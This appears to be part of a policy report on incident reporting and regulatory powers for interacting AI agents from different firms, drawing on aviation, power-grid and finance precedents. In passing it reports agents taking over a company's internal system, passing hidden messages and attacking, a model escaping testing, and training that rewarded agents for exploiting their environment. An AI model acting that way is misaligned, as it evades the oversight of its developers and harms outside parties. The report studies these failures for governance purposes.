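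All three leave out the medicines because they apply only when a system is dangerous or an agent disobeyed. A rule for interaction harm could instead be based on the outcome, for example by requiring a report when agents from two or more firms take part in a transaction that causes a loss above $1 million. The first firm to notice the loss would name the others from its handoff records, and each would add its part to one shared report.

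### Two channels in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. When the controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this to mean they could descend at once, while controllers thought pilots remained responsible for staying clear of high ground. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

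As in the medicines case, two organisations gave one phrase different meanings, and the firm that had discovered this had no routine way to tell the others.

The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports, because it had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. Its analysts remove names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA agreed not to penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, if the violation was not a crime or an accident and the person has had no other violation in the previous five years. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

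Accidents go to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can demand documents and testimony. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it. The Board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but does not decide who owes money. US law bars the Board's conclusions as evidence in damages suits, although victims can use the facts its staff collect.

The Board lets airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, who know the equipment better than its own staff do, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. This arrangement would suit an incident involving several firms' AI agents, since each firm understands only its own system. However, firms could steer the inquiry away from themselves. The research organisation RAND raised this conflict of interest in a study of the Board published around 2000, and recommended using more independent experts.

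### Near misses that nobody acted on

Collecting reports of near misses is not enough to prevent accidents. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter route passed so close to the landing path that aircraft following the rules could come within about 75 feet of each other vertically.

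The FAA already had data on close encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB found 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, in which the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. At least once a month since 2011, an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment had issued an instruction to avoid a helicopter.

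The NTSB made urgent recommendations six weeks after the accident, and the FAA then closed that part of the route. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the causes included the route's position and the FAA's failure to review its data regularly and to act on earlier recommendations. Many people had reported the danger, but nobody was required to move the route, however many reports came in.

The same could happen on an agent marketplace. Suppose the buyer and seller read a term differently in 200 of two million orders a year, and one in 2,000 of those misread orders ends in a $10 million loss. The yearly chance of a loss is then 10 per cent, the figure used earlier. If 100 firms share the orders, each sees about two harmless mix-ups a year and has little reason to investigate. Only someone who receives all 200 reports can see the pattern.

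That person should also have a duty to respond. Once 20 reports in three months concern the same message field, a rule could require the marketplace, within 30 days, to fix the field or explain in writing to its regulator why it has not. The threshold should be lower if a mistake could injure someone. Software can count the reports, so people need to examine only the fields that reach the threshold.

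### Keeping the evidence

An emergency response can destroy evidence that investigators need. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal system that its agents had taken over in early July, it erased the messages the agents had left for one another there. METR found that its own data lacked a small part of the agents' later activity.

Agents are also harder to examine after an incident than aircraft wreckage. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that an AI system may behave differently when rerun under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Investigators therefore need the exact model, its instructions and tools, and the records of the original run. The October practices call for companies to preserve models and test environments to the extent an investigation needs (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).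 Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

Logs kept by the victim are valuable because the agents' own records may be false. This is another reason for both sides to record each handoff.

How long to keep records depends on how long firms take to notice incidents. The TechRadar article reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. A marketplace that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine in any of these cases, but six months of logs would have covered all three.

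Once a firm detects an incident, it should send a preservation notice to every firm in its handoff records, and each of those firms should pass the notice on. In the medicines case, the storage company knew about the marketplace but not necessarily about all the agents behind it. Contracts could require these notices now. The workshop's participants wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

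### What the proposals of 2026 would change

An exchange run by the industry, such as the proposed SAFE, could probably start soonest because companies can create one without waiting for Congress. If only large AI developers belonged, Hugging Face and the storage company in the medicines case might not have been warned. Membership should therefore be open to deployers and marketplaces, and members should have to report incidents. Utilities had a strong reason to join their own safety institute and stay in it because their insurer required membership, and an AI exchange would need a similar condition.

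GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, made seven recommendations in September. Most respond directly to something that went wrong in July:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The warnings in May and June could have reached a regulator |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The main model would have been in scope although OpenAI never released it |
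| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI would have had less control over what outsiders examined |
| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents they were |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The agents' early messages might have survived |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting in May |
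| Check that developers make fixes, and share lessons | Other AI companies could have checked for the same weaknesses |

The first two are the most urgent because they would have produced a report before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed, but the Washington collision shows why the last one is just as important. A report in June would have helped only if an official had asked OpenAI why the test was still running.

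GovAI's list is aimed at frontier developers, so by itself it would not cover the medicines case either. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, partly because a developer cannot observe what others do with a model they have downloaded. Their argument concerns New York's RAISE Act, which defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They think better criteria would be an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works. Using those criteria would bring in many more small firms, which is a good reason to keep the first report short.

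Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. As Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports, it could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only when clear triggers are met and keep certain information confidential. The idea predates the July attack. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended combining incident reporting with an investigative safety board.

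This proposal is the strongest of the three for incidents between firms, provided that the investigator's powers cover every firm involved in the incident, not only listed AI developers. In the medicines case, the investigator would need records from a storage company, a marketplace and a parts supplier. An exchange can ask its members for such records, but it cannot compel a firm that never joined to provide them.

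An AI investigator could issue early warnings before its final report, as the NTSB did when it made urgent recommendations within weeks of the Washington collision. Waiting for the final report could be too slow, because the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish one, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. Limited capacity is a bigger worry than speed. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it called often unreliable, to read much of the material from a single company. An investigator should therefore take few cases and choose those from which other firms could learn the most, which may sometimes mean investigating a near miss before a larger loss.

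### Candour and accountability

A useful report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same information. If every report becomes evidence, companies will let their lawyers write the reports, and other firms will learn little from them.

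The opposite danger is that a company uses a safety inquiry to avoid blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because the words shift attention from managers' decisions to the software's behaviour. They count 64 days from the first warning to the last running model, during which OpenAI's staff twice let testing continue after an alert. They argue that an inquiry that starts with the model's behaviour may provide the company with a defence.

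This objection applies with some force to the METR inquiry, which excluded OpenAI managers' decisions. But research on the agents' behaviour is still useful. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Other developers need to know this, and it also resulted from people's choices. A proper investigation would ask both why the agents attacked and why the company kept running them after the warnings.

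The objection will be harder to apply when several firms' agents interact. In the medicines case, there was no alert for a manager to ignore. Investigators would have to ask why none of the three firms had the job of comparing the two meanings of "deadline". They could miss the cause if they looked only for a bad decision inside one company or only for a faulty agent.

Aviation rules strike a compromise: they protect what people volunteer and what investigators conclude, but leave the underlying facts open to courts. For AI agents, a body with no power to punish should receive near-miss reports from employees, victims and marketplaces as well as from developers. The narrow protection suggested earlier for firms' warnings would also suit these reports, and it should bind regulators as well as courts. The European Commission already says that filing a serious incident report under Article 55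 is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

That protection would end if a firm left the flaw in place. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported what its staff saw in May without giving prosecutors an admission to use against it, but its decision to resume testing on 7 July would not have been protected.

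## Dividing powers among regulators and across borders

A rule for interacting AI agents works only if some body has the power to apply it. The rules discussed so far need six powers: to set standards, see records, license auditors, order stops, investigate incidents and penalise firms. In the medicines case, a body with the first two could have prevented the loss by giving "deadline" a single meaning, or by noticing that the marketplace and the storage company used the word differently.

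None of the four governments in this table has given one body all six powers over interacting agents:

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | NIST, voluntary; some states, for large developers | EU lawmakers, with details from standards bodies | Sector regulators, each in its own field | The digital regulator IMDA, voluntary |
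| See records | Anyone with subpoena power, such as state attorneys general | AI Office or national authorities | Sector regulators; the AI Security Institute only by consent | Sector regulators |
| License auditors | No federal body; California is setting up a registry | National authorities, for some high-risk systems | Nobody | Nobody |
| Order stops | Courts; the Commerce Department, through export controls | AI Office or national authorities | Courts and sector regulators | Courts and sector regulators |
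| Investigate | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states, Congress | AI Office or national authorities | Sector regulators | Sector regulators |
| Penalise | FTC and states, through the courts | AI Office or national authorities | Courts and sector regulators | Courts and sector regulators |

### What Washington can require

The main federal scheme reviews single models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". It also directs three departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise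 mandatory licensing.

The administration finalised the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would need a basis in statute, and the order does not invoke one.

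In June, the government used export controls against Anthropic to stop a released model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The controls worked quickly, but the government had published no criteria, so other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar order.

In September, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of independent directors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards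 by the end of January.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders come from the intelligence services, the FTC, the defence department and the federal personnel office. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance. But with 120 days, the task force can only recommend who should hold which power. The accord and the pre-release framework also concern single companies' models, so neither lets a federal body see handoffs between different firms' agents.

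### Whether federal law should override state law

Most binding US rules on AI come from the states, and the federal government has spent a year trying to limit them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that December an executive order created a Justice Department group to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

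Industry wants one national standard because conflicting definitions and duties are expensive, especially for small firms. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

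Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has not acted and that states can try out different rules. At a December panel, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One of Fiefia's bills died in the Utah senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

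The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Trahan's revision would instead set minimum requirements and let more protective state laws stand, including the stricter rules that industry objects to. Someone would have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

This dispute may matter less for interacting agents than it seems. Even the original bill left states free to regulate deployers and users, so a state could still require a marketplace to keep handoff records. But a court might treat a marketplace that builds its own orchestrating agent as a developer, a doubt Congress could remove with a one-sentence clarification.

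A single national rule is most useful for record formats. If each of the 50 states defined a handoff record differently, firms' logs would be as hard to combine as they are now. States can impose different duties without causing this problem, since requiring more frequent tests does not make records incompatible. Congress could therefore set one format and a federal minimum for checks, and let states require more.

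### Europe's split between Brussels and the capitals

EU regulators have stronger powers than their US counterparts, but several bodies share those powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

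Under the EU's AI Act, an agent's supervisor depends partly on who built the agent and the model behind it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the current Act gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, when one company or group developed both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems. Financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services.

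Suppose the marketplace in the medicines case trained its own model, while developers A and B built their agents on other companies' models. The AI Office would supervise the marketplace's orchestrating agent, and national authorities would supervise the other two. If the marketplace then switched to another company's model, national authorities would take over supervision of its agent, even though the agent still did the same job.

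The Act lets the two levels work together in several ways. A national authority that cannot get information about the model behind a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a suspected violation, but the AI Office may take four months to decide whether to act. National authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two member states.

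The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. An agent that buys spare parts is not a high-risk system, so this duty would not have applied to it. If the duty had covered large marketplaces, the analysis could have revealed the two meanings of "deadline".

Staffing is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Citing Politico, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities and that six still had not chosen one this autumn. The AI Office needs national authorities' help with inspections, so these gaps weaken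 its powers too.

### Britain and Singapore rely on existing regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testers of advanced models, but it has no legal right to see them. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States for a time, and the institute resumed its tests only this autumn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government said in October that it was considering rules on reporting serious AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

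Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first of its kind. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four recommendations: organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, install technical controls, and enable its users to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do, whether it built or bought them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026).

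The framework might have saved the medicines, because a storage company that had assessed its agent's risks in advance would probably have required a person to approve the cancellation of a critical backup. However, its advice is meant for individual organisations, and no regulator has to check whether two organisations' sensible choices are compatible.

### One AI agency

One way to close these gaps is to give a single agency all six powers. It could hire scarce experts without competing for them with a dozen other regulators, and it could notice when the same fault appears in a hospital and a bank. In the medicines case, it would be clear who had to act.

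The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed something close to this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in UK law, including access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop a system. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But the proposal concentrates on developers of advanced models, and to prevent the medicines loss the regulator would also need records from a warehouse, a parts supplier and a marketplace.

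The first danger of a strong regulator is capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Until 2010 a single US agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected revenue from offshore oil and policed its safety. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers. As a useful safeguard, the committee's plan would have ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute supply the evidence, and the new regulator only enforce the result.

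A single regulator's mistakes also affect everyone. Suppose a regulator misses 20 per cent of dangerous flaws. If a second regulator with the same error rate independently reviews the same systems, only 4 per cent of the flaws will get past both. This supports having overlapping regulators, but not the EU's kind of split, where each authority reviews different systems. The second review adds little if it simply relies on the first.

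Binding rules are slow to write and change. An agency can issue emergency orders in the meantime, but these can be wrong. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. The aircraft kept flying with the flawed software, and a second one crashed four months later. An emergency order should therefore expire after a few months unless the regulator publishes evidence that it works.

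Creating such an agency would also mean taking powers from existing bodies. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in Congress are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the British government prefers to leave AI to sector regulators and has so far rejected a proposal for a single cyber regulator.

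### Sector regulators with a coordinating body

Supporters of sector regulators point out that an agent in a medicine warehouse raises different problems from one at a bank. A drug regulator already knows how quickly a vaccine spoils and can inspect the warehouse. But sector regulators can miss problems that span sectors, because the drug regulator would not normally examine the marketplace, and a consumer regulator who did would not ask about cooling units.

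Dividing oversight between regulators can cause problems, as it has in US finance. The SEC regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. The 2010 Flash Crash spread from futures to shares, so neither agency could explain it alone. They published a joint report within five months, but the Consolidated Audit Trail that the SEC then ordered still does not cover futures.

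Congress also split the regulation of swaps, contracts that let investors bet on prices without owning the underlying shares. Swaps on broad share indexes went to the CFTC, which began collecting data on swaps at the end of 2012. Swaps on a single company's shares went to the SEC, which did not start until November 2021. Eight months earlier, the investment firm Archegos collapsed after using such swaps to make very large bets through several banks. Each bank could see only its own trades with Archegos, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

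The Financial Stability Oversight Council, created in 2010, is supposed to prevent this. It brings the heads of the main US financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. It can recommend that a regulator adopt a rule, and the regulator must do so or explain in writing why not. This power has had some effect. In 2012 the SEC lacked the votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published its own proposals that November, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014.

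The council's strongest power, placing a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, has proved harder to use. The council did this to four companies, but a court overturned its decision on the insurer MetLife in 2016, and by late 2018 none of the four was still under that supervision. A coordinator for AI would need clearer criteria and a power it could use regularly, such as naming one regulator to lead on each incident and giving it a deadline.

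Financial regulators have also begun to supervise technology suppliers on which many banks depend, since this shared dependence poses a problem similar to correlated failure. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors combined these registers to find the most widely used suppliers, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One EU financial authority leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand records and carry out inspections. It cannot order a supplier to fix a weakness, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

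UK regulators can give such suppliers binding orders, but only after the Treasury has designated them. The rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had designated none. The EU's power is weaker but has reached more suppliers so far, because supervisors could use the registers to see where to start. An AI coordinator could use the bills of materials in an agent registry in the same way.

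### Private bodies under public supervision

The third arrangement leaves the technical work to private bodies and has a government agency approve their rules and check their performance. Its supporters argue that private bodies can pay for expertise and update standards faster than a legislature. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are one version, but each verifier would examine one developer. The electricity industry has a version that covers interactions between firms.

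On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The local utility's alarm software had stopped working, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The regional coordinator's monitoring tool was also down for much of the afternoon, and the coordinator had no joint procedure with the neighbouring coordinator for handling trouble near their boundary. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found several violations of the industry's standards, but these were voluntary and nobody could impose a fine.

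In 2005, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid. A private non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards with the industry, and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies. When the standards became mandatory in June 2007, companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. Most Canadian provinces apply many of the same standards under their own laws.

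Regional reliability coordinators watch the grid across many utilities' territories. They can order a utility to act, including by cutting off customers, and the utility must generally obey unless doing so would be unsafe or illegal. A similar coordinator for a large marketplace would resolve both questions in the medicines case. It would see all the orders and delivery reports, and would have to hold a cancellation when the two did not match.

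The grid also shows the limits of mandatory rules. In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes. Investigators found that operators still had too little information about one another's networks. In February of that year, a severe freeze had shut down power plants in Texas. Regulators recommended protecting plants against cold, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Another freeze in 2021 cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. Mandatory rules on preparing for cold did not take effect until 2023.

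Part of the delay arises because the industry drafts its own standards. The federal commission can tell NERC to address a problem but cannot write the standard itself. A supervisor for AI agents should be able to impose a temporary standard if the industry body misses a deadline.

### Overlapping voluntary authorities

In polycentric governance, many independent bodies each set rules for part of a system, and none is in overall charge. For AI agents, these could include marketplaces, insurers, payment services and standards groups. Reid and colleagues expect any governance of the open environment to emerge this way. Supporters like that each body can experiment and that one body's mistake need not spread to the rest. Polycentric governance can also begin before governments agree on anything.

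Website security shows that such a system can have force. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many issuers, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 hackers obtained a false certificate for Google's sites from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, which kept the break-in quiet for weeks. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within a month. Google's Chrome later began requiring issuers to record new certificates in public logs, so anyone can look for false ones.

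This works because a few browser makers stand between every issuer and almost every user. Marketplaces and payment services could do the same for AI agents by refusing those whose registry has failed an audit. But in the medicines case, the marketplace earned fees from the trade and had no duty to look for problems. Reid and colleagues point to coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

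Competition law is another obstacle. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. US law lowers the potential damages for groups that notify the government of joint standards work. A group that sets standards for agents should use that protection and avoid discussing prices.

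The four arrangements would have dealt with the medicines case as follows:

| Arrangement | Who sees the whole interaction? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agency | The agency, if its powers reach firms that only use AI | The agency |
| Sector regulators with a coordinating body | The coordinating body, if regulators must share records | The regulator it names, if its decision is binding |
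| Private body under public supervision | The private body, for firms that must join | The private body, or its supervisor if it fails |
| Overlapping voluntary authorities | Whoever the firms choose to tell | Nobody, unless contracts say so |

Combining the second and third options is probably the most practical choice. Sector regulators would keep their powers over their own firms, and a coordinating body would decide who leads when an incident crosses a boundary. A supervised private body would write the standards for handoffs and monitor the largest marketplaces, as grid coordinators monitor power lines. This avoids building a new agency from scratch and gives two bodies a chance to notice the same fault. The main risk is that each waits for the other to act, so the law should name the body that must act first.

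### When the firms are in three countries

Suppose the storage company is in Chicago, the marketplace in Dublin and the supplier in Singapore. US drug regulators could inspect the storage company but would have no direct power to demand the marketplace's records. European regulators would have few duties to enforce, because none of the agents is high-risk. Singapore's framework is voluntary. Like the firms that checked only their own agents, each government could be satisfied with the firm in its own country.

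Countries solved a similar problem in aviation by agreeing on minimum standards and recognising each other's certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where the aircraft is registered, if the registering country's requirements meet the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets that minimum. A country that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO also audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results.

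ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an aircraft. Countries comply mainly because others can refuse their airlines. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, although the United States did not restore Thailand's full rating until 2025.

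When countries accept each other's certificates, one regulator's mistake can also spread. Other countries had largely relied on the US certification of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU followed the next day, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. A country should therefore be able to stop accepting another's certificates at once and explain its evidence afterwards.

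### What AI lacks

Three conditions make aviation easier to govern than AI agents. First, two manufacturers build most large airliners. A few companies provide most of the AI models that businesses use, but anyone can build an agent on a freely downloadable model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US pre-release framework leaves out such models and was never going to cover Chinese developers. Second, an airline needs a licence to operate, while a company can deploy an agent without telling anyone. Third, officials can ground an aircraft where it lands, but an agent's messages cross borders in a fraction of a second and no official inspects them.

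Shipping may be a closer comparison, since owners can choose where to register their ships. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) recommends copying shipping's tracking systems and treaties. Both have limits, because crews can switch off their trackers and owners can register ships in countries with lax supervision. As a backstop, a group of mostly European countries has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its ports since 1982. Inspectors visit ships with poor records more often and can detain dangerous ones, wherever they are registered.

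For AI agents, the nearest equivalents of ports are large marketplaces, cloud hosts and payment services. They are few enough to supervise, and a government can regulate those that do business in its territory. The EU already claims this kind of authority. A Commission official said the AI Act does not cover models during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

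Governments could start by recognising one another's agent registries and record formats, which are easier to compare than judgements about whether a model is safe. They should also agree that the regulator in a marketplace's home country leads on incidents in that marketplace and must share the evidence with the other regulators within days. They should wait to recognise one another's test results until each country can repeat the other's tests. Britain's recent loss of access to US models shows that repeating tests requires a written agreement on access, because access that depends on goodwill can end suddenly.
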